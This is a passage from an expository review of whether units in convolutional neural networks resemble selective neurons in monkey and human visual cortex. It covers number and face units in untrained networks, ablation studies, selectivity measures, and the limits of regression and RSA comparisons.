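When Zhang and Wu also gave the original 336-image test to a network with random weights, 12.8% of units passed, more than in the trained network. The averaged tuning curves of these units looked like those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu thought it absurd that an untrained network should have a number sense, so they took the result as proof that the test was faulty.

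A group at KAIST, a South Korean university, treated much the same result as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the values of the weights but destroys the arrangement that training gave them. Number-tuned units still appeared, in tests that again used three sets of dot displays. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim, Jang and others reported such units in networks that had never been trained.

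According to a KAIST summary of the work, Kim's group also proposed a mechanism in which some units in earlier layers respond more as the number of dots rises and others respond less. A later unit that adds these responses together can respond most to a number in between.

Suppose an increasing unit responds to displays of 1, 4, 16 and 30 dots with values of 2, 8, 11 and 12, and a decreasing unit responds with 10, 8, 4 and 0. A later unit that adds the two responses with equal weight gives 12, 16, 15 and 12, so it prefers 4 dots. If it weights the increasing unit three times as heavily, it gives 16, 32, 37 and 36, so it prefers 16. Random weights produce many such combinations, so different units prefer different numbers.

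Nasr and colleagues had rejected this kind of explanation for their own network. Only 0.5% of the units in its last layer had responses that rose or fell steadily with number, and silencing all of them hardly changed the proportion of units tuned to number. The explanation could still be right for untrained networks, since training might produce number tuning in a different way.

Later studies used harder tests. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) replaced dots with photorealistic scenes with varied objects and surroundings. They could decode number from the combined activity of units in object-trained networks, but untrained networks did not distinguish the numbers and seemed to respond to simple image statistics instead. The researchers caution against using untrained networks as models of early number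 ability. According to Brandes and colleagues, leaving out the supposedly number-selective units even improved decoding in Chapalain's trained network. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) also found a difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, and attributed the coding of number in real scenes to repeated exposure to images.

The most recent retest is *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include Jang from the KAIST group. It found that 7.7% of units in an untrained AlexNet were number-selective, compared with 5.7% in a trained one, though the trained network's units were more sharply tuned. When a simple classifier used the units to decide which of two displays had more dots, the two networks performed almost equally well, at 84.5% and 85.4%.

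Cho and colleagues then used black and white dots and trained a classifier to choose the display with the larger proportion of white ones. In some pairs, that display had fewer white dots, such as 4 out of 6 compared with 10 out of 20. On these pairs, the untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%. When count and proportion agreed, the untrained network scored 76.9% and the trained one 78.9%. Young children also do poorly when count and proportion conflict, and improve with age.

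To see what training had changed, Cho and colleagues compared how the whole layer's activity varied with number and with proportion. Training made the two patterns more distinct in all 12 network designs they tested. Training on unlabelled synthetic images had a similar effect if the images had enough structure, so the improvement did not depend on photographs or object naming. Training with randomly shuffled labels made the patterns less distinct than in untrained networks.

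The share of selective units, which first drew attention to these networks, is nearly the same in a trained network as in an untrained one, and slightly higher in the untrained one. Nasr and colleagues' number units therefore do not show that learning to recognise objects produces number tuning.

### Face units with random weights

Neurons that respond much more to faces than to other objects are among the best-known selective neurons in IT. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues, also from KAIST, tested whether an AlexNet with random weights would contain units that respond to faces in a similar way.

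They used 200 greyscale images from each of six classes: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. To keep simple properties from distinguishing the classes, they matched the images for brightness, contrast, size and position, placed the objects on scrambled backgrounds, and kept images about as similar within classes as between them. A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher (p < 0.001) than its response to every other class.

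In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth and last convolutional layer passed. Fewer than 22 would pass if responses were unrelated to image class. The share that passed rose from 0.008% in the first layer to about 0.6% in the fifth.

To measure the strength of the preference, Baek and colleagues used a face-selectivity index:

FSI = (F − N) / √((s² + t²) / 2)

Here F and N are the average responses to faces and to everything else, and s and t are the standard deviations of those responses. An index of 1 means the gap between the averages is as large as the typical spread. On average, the units' indices were close to those of 158 face-selective neurons from monkey IT, but the two sets of values were distributed differently.

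Several tests support calling these units face-selective. The units also responded more to faces than to non-face objects in four other sets of images. They responded less when the researchers scrambled the parts of a face or kept only its texture, so eyes or skin alone were not enough for a full response. A classifier using 465 face units could tell faces from other objects about as well as one using all the units in the layer. However, classifiers could also detect faces using units that preferred the other classes, so the face units were not essential for detecting faces.

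The effect of training on the face units depended on the images. When Baek and colleagues added a category of faces to the training photographs, the network had fewer but more selective face units than before training. Training on photographs without recognisable faces made the units less selective. Baek and colleagues compare this with monkeys that grew up without seeing faces and did not develop normal face regions. But the standard photographs, which include faces without labelling them, also made the units less selective. Exposure to faces therefore sharpened the tuning in this network only when it also learned faces as a category.

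### Innate wiring or a large search

Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections present early in development could give an infant animal a rough selectivity for faces, which experience then refines. They cite biological evidence such as neurons broadly tuned to faces in monkeys about a month old, and face-selective brain regions in adults blind since birth. The monkey finding is weaker evidence, because monkeys that age have already seen many faces.

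A sceptic could argue that a large random network will contain units that pass almost any test of selectivity, so finding such units tells us little about neurons. Counts for other classes of image give this view some support. Baek and colleagues counted 465 face units, and in the same networks they counted 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Physiologists have found large clusters of face neurons in IT but nothing comparable for horns, so random weights do not explain what makes faces special in the monkey brain.

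Baek and colleagues tested untrained networks on the thousand categories that AlexNet normally learns and found selective units for only 39 of them, so "almost any test" is an exaggeration. Categories whose images formed a tighter cluster in the network's responses tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. Faces and gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers, both have a simple and distinctive layout. Physiologists could look for the same bias towards certain categories in newborn animals. If neurons in a newborn's visual cortex were as selective for gazanias as for faces, the random-wiring account would gain real support.

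Without such recordings, the untrained networks are poor evidence that newborn animals have face or number neurons. Random weights would produce the units whether or not the animals had the neurons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for a search that was bound to find a match. The networks do show that experience is not always necessary for this kind of tuning, so the complexity of a neuron's preference is not enough to establish that the neuron learned it.

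Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with wiring in the brain also has limits. Random connections would not explain why face neurons appear in the same regions in different animals. That consistency probably requires genetic instructions. The growth of the random connections might also depend on such instructions, in which case the selectivity would be innate but not exactly spontaneous.

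*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a 2022 study from the same group, reports units that keep their preference for an object as its position, size or angle changes. By contrast, the curvature units that Pospisil and colleagues tested tolerated shifts in position much less without training than with it. The difference may depend partly on which units were selected, because a layer can contain some tolerant units even if its typical unit is not.

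### Why some face neurons respond alike to left and right profiles

The networks discussed so far show that a kind of tuning can occur but only loosely explain why. Networks offer a better explanation of mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning. In 2010 Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao reported recordings from several face-selective regions of macaque IT. In one region, AL, many neurons responded similarly to the left and right profiles of a head but differently to a front view.

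This preference is odd because a left profile and a right profile have less in common, pixel by pixel, than either has with a view turned slightly towards the front. If neurons were gradually learning to ignore viewpoint, we would expect them to respond alike to neighbouring views before opposite ones.

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, found the same tuning in the last, fully connected layers of object-trained networks. They traced it to a sequence of causes:

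1. A head is roughly the same on both sides, so its left profile is nearly the mirror image of its right profile. The same is true of many other things, such as cars and animals.
2. A network that learns to distinguish categories of symmetric objects has to give an image and its mirror image the same label.
3. This training makes the middle layers reflection-equivariant. If someone flips the image from left to right, the pattern of responses flips too but otherwise stays much the same. Repeating a filter across the image does not guarantee this, because a filter for an edge with its lighter side on the left may not respond at all to the mirror image of that edge.
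4. A later unit with a large receptive field combines responses from the whole width of the image. Flipping the pattern moves the responses around without changing their total, so the unit responds equally to both profiles.

As a simplified example, suppose a middle layer responds to a left profile with 5, 1 and 0 at three positions from left to right. Its response to the right profile is then 0, 1 and 5. A later unit that adds the three values gets 6 for either profile, but only 3 for a front view that produces 1, 1 and 1. Like neurons in AL, this unit responds more strongly to profiles but does not distinguish left from right. The large receptive field matters because a unit that received input from the left position alone would get 5 for the left profile and 0 for the right.

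Farzmahdi and colleagues tested this account by varying the objects and the training. The tuning appeared for several categories of symmetric object, not only faces. It also appeared for faces in networks trained on images without faces. Neither result would be expected if the tuning were a special adaptation for recognising faces.

The explanation also predicts that neurons outside an animal's face regions will have mirror-symmetric tuning for other symmetric objects, including kinds the animal has never seen.

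It is uncertain whether the brain develops mirror-symmetric tuning in the same way. The cortex has no shared filters, so neurons with receptive fields on the left and right of the image would have to develop matching, mirror-reversed preferences separately. Baek and colleagues also found some face units with mirror-symmetric tuning in random networks, so a few such units can arise without the training that Farzmahdi and colleagues describe. Recording from AL in very young monkeys could help distinguish the two accounts. Finding that mirror-symmetric neurons are rare at first and become common as the animals see more symmetric objects would favour learning over random wiring.

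## Object-selective units: whether the network uses what its units prefer

The face units that Baek and colleagues found were not essential for detecting faces, so a unit's preference doesn't show that recognition depends on that unit. Such dependence is hard to test for a neuron but easy to test for a unit. A researcher can ablate the unit, which means forcing its response to zero, and count the extra mistakes the network makes.

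Ablation experiments have given conflicting answers, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure selectivity for objects.

### How selective the "object detectors" are

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale and colleagues compared the measures that different groups had used. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in AlexNet's fifth, sixth and seventh layers to 721,536 photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly. Three of the measures are:

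- **Class selectivity**, S = (A − B) / (A + B), where A is the unit's average response to its preferred class and B is its average response to all other images. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Precision**, the share of the 60 images with the strongest responses that belong to one class. An earlier group had called a unit an object detector if this share exceeded 0.75.
- **Informedness**, which treats the unit as an alarm that goes off above some threshold. It is the share of the class that sets off the alarm (recall), plus the share of other images that don't (specificity), minus 1. Gale and colleagues used the class and threshold that gave each unit its highest score.

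A unit can score high on S and low on informedness, or the reverse. Suppose a unit is shown 100 photographs of butterflies and 900 of other things. Its response is 10 to ten of the butterflies, 1 to 18 of the other photographs, and 0 to the rest. The average response is 1 for butterflies and 0.02 for other photographs, so S is 0.98/1.02 = 0.96. But no threshold above 0 picks out more than ten of the butterflies, so informedness is only 0.1. A second unit responds with 11 to every butterfly and 9 to everything else. Its S is 0.1, but a threshold of 10 separates the two groups perfectly, so its informedness is 1.

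The measures also gave conflicting results for real units. In AlexNet's seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. FC6-1199, a unit in the sixth layer, had a class selectivity of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly were monarch butterflies. But it did not respond to 72 of the 1,241 monarch images. Its informedness was 0.82, and about 99% of the images that activated it above the threshold used for that score were not monarchs.

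That last figure is better than it sounds, because only one image in 580 showed a monarch. A unit from another network shows how much rarity matters. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and kitchens. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although no training label mentioned them. In a separate collection with a thousand classes, two of them aeroplanes, a simple threshold on this unit's response told aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

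Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and informedness is their sum minus one, so the unit's informedness was 0.71. Suppose recall and specificity were both 0.856, and one image in 500 showed an aeroplane. Among 10,000 images, the unit would detect about 17 of the 20 aeroplanes and wrongly classify about 1,437 other images as aeroplanes. Nearly 99% of its detections would be false.

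Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in the hidden layers between input and output. They found no unit that responded more to every image of one class than to any image of another class. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology. The units clearly carry some information about objects, but none reliably identifies an object by itself.

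Human judgement is also an unreliable measure. For each of many units, Gale and colleagues synthesized 100 images designed to activate it strongly, then asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for 59% of output units, but for fewer than 5% of units in the fifth and sixth layers. For one fifth-layer unit, volunteers saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor".

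### Switching units off

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared each unit's class selectivity, S, with how much ablating the unit harmed the network's performance. In convolutional networks, they ablated a filter's whole feature map at once.

In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

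*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, whereas deleting non-selective units reduced it. Networks with both kinds of unit still performed best.

Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A unit tuned to vertical edges may respond about equally to dogs and cars, and so have a class selectivity near 0, yet later layers may depend heavily on it. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which ablating units strongly tuned to orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating weakly tuned ones. We therefore can't infer from the class selectivity results whether AlexNet needs its curvature units.

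Ablating one unit at a time can also miss a unit's contribution if another unit provides the same signal. Suppose two units signal snow and a later unit uses whichever response is larger. Removing either changes little, but removing both leaves the network without a snow signal. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues found no benefit of selectivity when they ablated single units, but a mild one when they ablated many together.

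Overall accuracy can also hide severe damage to one class. If ablating a unit cuts accuracy on one of a thousand equally common classes from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) addressed this problem in reply to Morcos and colleagues. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary, ablating class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred, and gains on other classes often offset the loss.

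Bau and colleagues measured the damage class by class in their scene network. They used the training photographs to rank the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising a given scene, then ablated groups of them and tested the network on new photographs. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. This table gives the results, with the accuracy of guessing in the last row:

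| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. The 20 units for ski resorts would seem hardly to matter if one looked only at the last column.

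This is good evidence that the network uses these units, but it doesn't overturn the finding of Morcos and colleagues. Bau and colleagues chose units by the damage their removal caused, then examined what those units responded to. Morcos and colleagues started from selectivity and tested whether it predicted damage. Important units may respond to sensible things even if many units that do so are unimportant. Bau and colleagues did find that units important for many scenes matched recognisable visual concepts more closely, so the two properties are somewhat related.

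### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to work with. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises to

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

When α is zero, this is ordinary training. A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalises it, so that the network must learn to classify images using less selective units.

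With ordinary training, an 18-layer network that classified small photographs into 200 categories had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Much stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

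The penalty might move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity, and found that this maximum fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it changed little. That exception makes sense, because a network that classifies objects has to separate the classes somewhere before its output.

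These experiments are strong evidence that networks can classify images with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. But an ordinary network may still use its selective units, even if it could have learned to classify images another way.

### More recent tests

Later results have also been mixed. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that ablating highly selective units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases.

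In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle got clearer effects by ablating groups of units that preferred the same category. Their networks had learned without labels, by comparing images. The pattern of recognition errors depended on whether the ablated units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. For example, a network without its scene-selective units had trouble recognising places and large objects.

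Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, tested how well selectivity identifies the important parts of a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The network contains filters whose removal specifically impairs face recognition. By one measure, based on a ratio of responses, up to 20% of units were face-selective, while by three others at most 3% were. The ratio measure correlated best with how much damage removing each filter caused, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29. So even when a network has parts that specialise in faces, their selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on them.

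Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, asked whether selective units resemble selective parts of the brain in more than their preferred category. They used brain scans of eight people, which measure activity in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. They identified units in 35 trained networks that responded much more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category, by showing the networks the same images used to locate the corresponding brain regions.

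They then compared average responses to 515 other photographs. After correction for noise, the median correlation between people was 0.98 for the face region, 0.99 for the body region and about 1 for the scene region. The best network fell short of these values by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. Some other human brain regions resembled the human face region more closely than the network's face-selective units did.

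Face-selective units distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the face-selective brain region did. The scene-selective brain region responded much less when people were present, while scene-selective units were less affected. Testing the same network with different sets of images also identified very different units as selective.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also predicted the brain responses from weighted sums of units. Leaving out all the category-selective units hardly affected the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse. This tested which units help to predict brain responses, not which ones the network needs for its own task. The result still weakens the case for using face-selective units to learn about face-selective cortex, although brain scans can't show how closely a unit resembles any single neuron.

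### Selectivity in IT neurons

A direct comparison with neurons has to use a measure that works for recordings. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Bryan Tripp took earlier recordings of 674 IT neurons responding to 806 images and showed nearly the same images to AlexNet and VGG-16. Tripp's measure of selectivity was excess kurtosis, which is high when a few responses lie far from the average:

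K = (average of (r − m)⁴) / s⁴ − 3

Here r is the response to each image, m is the average response and s is the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 makes K zero when the responses follow a bell curve. A unit that gives 1 to one image in a hundred and 0 to the rest scores 95, and one that gives 1 to half the images and 0 to the rest scores −2. K does not take the images' classes into account, so a unit that responded only to one particular chair and one particular fish would also score high.

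The same formula gives the sparseness of the response to a single image if r is the response of each unit or neuron to that image. Sparseness was similar in the networks and in IT. In IT, sparseness exceeded selectivity, but in the last three layers of both networks, selectivity exceeded sparseness. Units were therefore generally more selective than neurons by this measure. The networks' high selectivity came largely from units that responded very rarely.

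Part of this difference could come from Tripp's use of the 674 units in each layer with the highest peak responses, which may favour units that respond strongly to a few images. The objects also stood on plain grey backgrounds, unlike the photographs on which the networks had trained. But the result is a reason not to infer how selective IT neurons are from how selective a network's units are.

Gale and colleagues say that the limited selectivity of AlexNet's units is not necessarily a problem for using such networks as theories of human vision. One reason is that nobody has settled how selective cortical neurons are, and few experiments on neurons have used comparable tests.

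Another possible explanation is that the cortex, unlike AlexNet, has to keep several things in mind at once. If the patterns of activity for several words overlap, their sum may be ambiguous. Small networks that learned to remember a series of words developed units that responded more to one letter or word than to any other, but the same kind of network did not when it learned one word at a time. Neurons might therefore be highly selective for a reason unrelated to naming objects in photographs. The explanation is tentative because the memory networks were tiny, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge, but it means weak selectivity in AlexNet is poor evidence of weak selectivity in the brain.

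### Stimulating and silencing face neurons

For face-selective neurons, physiologists don't have to rely on selectivity alone. The neurons cluster together, which makes it possible to stimulate or silence many of them at once. Hu and colleagues cite several experiments of this kind:

- In 2006, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky reported that small electric currents in face-selective parts of IT made monkeys more likely to judge an unclear image to be a face.
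- In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating face-selective regions of the human brain distorted the perception of faces.
- In 2017, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald silenced a face-selective region in monkeys with a drug, and the animals became worse at detecting faces.
- In the same year, Moeller and colleagues tested objects as well as faces, and found that stimulating face regions also altered the perception of some objects.

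These results are much better evidence of use than a tuning curve, since changing the neurons' activity changed what the animal or person perceived. But they concern clusters of neurons, so they don't establish what any one neuron contributes. The effect on other objects also shows that a region may contribute to perceiving more than its preferred stimulus.

Nothing comparable supports the claim that a network unit, or a V4 neuron, encodes curvature. AlexNet's unit Conv5-144 responds to wolves' ears and steeples, which is evidence of what it prefers. To test whether AlexNet uses that signal, a researcher could ablate the unit, alone and together with similar ones, and check whether the network gets worse at recognising wolves and churches in particular. Even a clear result would apply only to AlexNet. Physiologists might be able to run a similar experiment in V4 by silencing one of the patches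 of curvature-preferring neurons that Tang and colleagues found, then testing whether the monkey has more trouble telling apart curved outlines than straight ones.

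## Predicting recordings from whole layers of units

Most researchers who compare CNNs with the brain measure how well all the units in a layer together predict each neuron's responses, rather than looking for a single unit that behaves like the neuron. The results are the main evidence that CNNs are good models of visual cortex, but what they imply about the selectivity of any one neuron is much less clear.

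### A weighted sum for each neuron

For each neuron, the researchers look for the weighted sum of the units' responses that comes closest to the neuron's own responses to the same photographs. The predicted response to image x is

r̂(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵢ · mᵢ(x)

Here mᵢ(x) is the response of unit i to the image, cᵢ is that unit's weight, and c₀ is a constant. Every neuron gets its own weights, but the network stays as it was after training.

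If a layer has more units than there are photographs, some set of weights will usually reproduce the neuron's responses exactly, noise included. To prevent this, many researchers use ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

Σ [r(x) − r̂(x)]² + λ · Σ cᵢ²

The first sum is the squared error over all the images. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so the fit uses large weights only when they reduce the error enough to offset the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then test the prediction on images they didn't use to choose the weights.

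The last step is to correct for noise. Even a perfect model couldn't predict the part of a neuron's response that changes when the same photograph appears again. Researchers estimate the share of the variance that repeats, called the explainable variance, and divide the share the model predicts by it. If 60% of the variance repeats and the model predicts 30% of the total variance, its score is 50%.

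Researchers use a weighted sum of units rather than the single best unit because they don't expect neurons to match one to one even between two monkeys, as Cao and Yamins point out. Ideally, predicting a V4 neuron would take about as many units from a network as neurons from another monkey's V4.

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) used regression, already a standard tool, to test networks designed to recognise objects. *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset for modelling a different visual pathway, describes the study as a landmark.

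The recordings came from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, in two monkeys. A site is the position of one electrode, which may pick up more than one neuron. The 5,760 images showed computer-generated objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, in many positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds.

Yamins and colleagues first evaluated nearly 6,000 small networks. Networks that categorised the objects better tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those with designs optimised for categorisation. The best categorisers were as good at predicting IT as networks with designs optimised for that purpose.

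They then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design by how well it recognised a different set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for a model of V2. A hypothetical model given each object's exact category did worse than the network in IT and predicted almost nothing in V4, so the network's ability to distinguish categories can't by itself explain the V4 result.

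Yamins and colleagues contrast this approach with attempts to describe V4 neurons by geometric features such as curvature. Their network predicts about half of the explainable variance without anyone having to name the features. That is an advantage for prediction, but the score does little to show whether V4 neurons are selective for curvature, because a weighted sum need not share the preferences of the units in it.

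### Comparing the distances between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares units to neurons without fitting weights. For every pair of images, the researcher measures how much the units' responses to the two images differ. The researcher then does the same with the neurons and correlates the two lists of differences.

Here is an invented example with three images, two units and three neurons:

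| | Face A | Face B | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Neuron 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A simple measure of the distance between two images is the sum of the differences in response. For the units, the two faces are 1 apart, face A and the chair are 4 + 2 = 6 apart, and face B and the chair are 3 + 2 = 5 apart. For the neurons, the same distances are 2, 12 and 10. Each neural distance is double the corresponding distance for the units, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

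Yet both units respond most to faces, and all three neurons respond most to the chair. RSA measures how similar a population's responses to different images are, so the score can be perfect even when every unit has the opposite preference to every neuron. Regression has a similar limitation. Its weights can be negative, so a unit that prefers faces can help predict a neuron that prefers chairs.

Three distances can easily agree by chance, but real studies use many more. Yamins and colleagues used 64 objects, which form 2,016 pairs. They applied RSA to the responses that their network predicted for the IT sites, and the match with the real IT responses was close to the limit set by noise. The predictions also captured how IT arranges objects from categories that the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

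### What the scores suggest about the purpose of V4

Because networks trained to classify objects predict V4 responses well, many researchers have concluded that V4 helps to classify objects. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with networks trained on other tasks. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 networks from an earlier computer vision project. The networks had the same design and learned from the same photographs, but each learned a different task, such as classifying objects or scenes, finding edges, estimating depth or working out the orientation of surfaces.

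Cadena and colleagues recorded single neurons in two monkeys and kept the 202 in V4 and 342 in V1 that were reliable enough. They showed the monkeys about 10,000 greyscale photographs once each to fit the weights, and another 75 at least 40 times each to test the predictions.

Networks trained to classify scenes or objects predicted the responses of V4 neurons best, with average correlations of 0.412 for scenes and 0.409 for objects. Networks trained on tasks that involve three-dimensional structure came next, achieving 81% of the improvement that scene classification made over an untrained network. Networks trained to find edges or other points of interest in the flat image did no better than the untrained one. The training task mattered much less in V1, where networks trained on quite different tasks all scored about 0.69.

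Combining two networks always predicted V4 better than either alone, so the other tasks added some predictive power to classification. But the pair of object and scene classification scored 0.432, about as good as any pair, and adding a third task improved this score by only 0.4% on average. Cadena and colleagues conclude that V4 mainly serves classification, and that this goal could produce the selectivity for flat and solid shape that physiologists have found there.

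That reading is reasonable, but the margins are small and other changes to a network had larger effects. Every network trained on the ImageNet photographs predicted V4 better than the best of the 23, and one reached 0.479. The monkeys had also viewed ImageNet photographs, so this difference may be due more to the networks' familiarity with that kind of image than to a better account of V4. A network trained without labels did about as well as one trained to name objects, so V4's responses could be useful for classification without having been shaped by it.

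Another of the ImageNet networks had been trained to rely more on shape, as people do, but it predicted V4 recordings no better than the usual networks, which rely on texture. Perhaps V4 carries both kinds of information about equally, or perhaps an average over photographs can't show which one a network uses, because shape and texture vary together in them.

### Which features produce the prediction

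*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes this second possibility central to its objection to such scores. The paper distinguishes controlled experiments from what it calls prediction-based experiments. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing, such as replacing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, and observes the effect. In a prediction-based experiment, the images differ in many ways at once, and the researcher calculates one overall score for each model.

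Their main example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict recordings and behaviour. One set of its recordings comes from monkeys that viewed objects at systematically varied sizes, positions and orientations. Brain-Score averages over all these variations, so its score doesn't test whether a network responds to changes in size or position as the neurons do. It also averages over the conditions of a behavioural study designed to test hypotheses about shape.

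Bowers and colleagues go further and claim that deep networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". They want researchers to judge models by whether they reproduce the results of controlled experiments.

The journal published replies alongside the article. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often fail to account for known facts about perception. They would keep deep learning but train and test networks on problems closer to those that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene and preparing to act. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the mismatch between network and human strategies is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, and they recommend better data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci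 (2023) are the most favourable to networks and value one general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena over a separate model for each.

In these replies, no one defends the inference from a high score to a shared mechanism, which is the inference that matters for selectivity. The objection is also much weaker against some of the single-unit studies, because they are controlled experiments of the kind that Bowers and colleagues recommend. Pospisil and colleagues moved the same shapes to new positions, and Farzmahdi and colleagues varied the objects and the training one at a time.

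Controlled tests don't always find differences between networks and people. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes changes to the stimulus that affected people and CNNs in the same way. It also suggests that the stimulus itself may produce the shared pattern, without any similarity in mechanism.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, tried to show directly that a high score can come from the wrong features. They added a small patch to each of the images that monkeys had viewed during recordings from IT. The position of the patch indicated the object's category. Networks trained on these images relied entirely on the patch and performed at about chance without it.

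In one version, categories that were far apart in the monkeys' IT responses also had patches that were far apart in the image. The network trained on this version had as high an RSA score with IT as a normally trained network. When Dujmović and colleagues arranged the patches in other ways, the score fell significantly.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that a misleading feature could plausibly happen to have the right arrangement, because categories form natural hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape. In another experiment, they placed the patches according to such a hierarchy, with animate things near the bottom of the image, inanimate things near the top, and finer groupings within each. The network then matched human IT about as well as a normal network did, although they had not used the brain data to place the patches.

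These experiments show that two systems can get a high RSA score without using the same features, but not how often this happens in practice. The monkeys never saw the patches, so the networks and the neurons were responding to different images, and the patch-reliant networks scored poorly on the original images. The regression results for V4 are also harder to explain this way, because a network that relies on patches has learned little except the category, and Yamins and colleagues found that category information predicts almost nothing in V4. Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA useful for rejecting models but risky for selecting them.

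Tests with photographs can also miss differences between what a network ignores and what a person ignores. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested for such differences with model metamers, which are artificial images that produce almost the same responses in a chosen layer as a natural image does. Metamers for the late layers of a network often looked like noise to people, though the network classified them as the original object. A network's score on the usual comparisons with brains did little to predict how recognisable its metamers were. A layer can therefore predict responses to photographs well and still discard differences that matter to human vision, because ordinary photographs rarely differ in those ways.

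### The same output from different units

Guest and Martin's logical objection was that similar output doesn't prove similar mechanisms. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far the two can come apart in a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has two layers of weights and no rectification, so its output is

y = W₂ W₁ x

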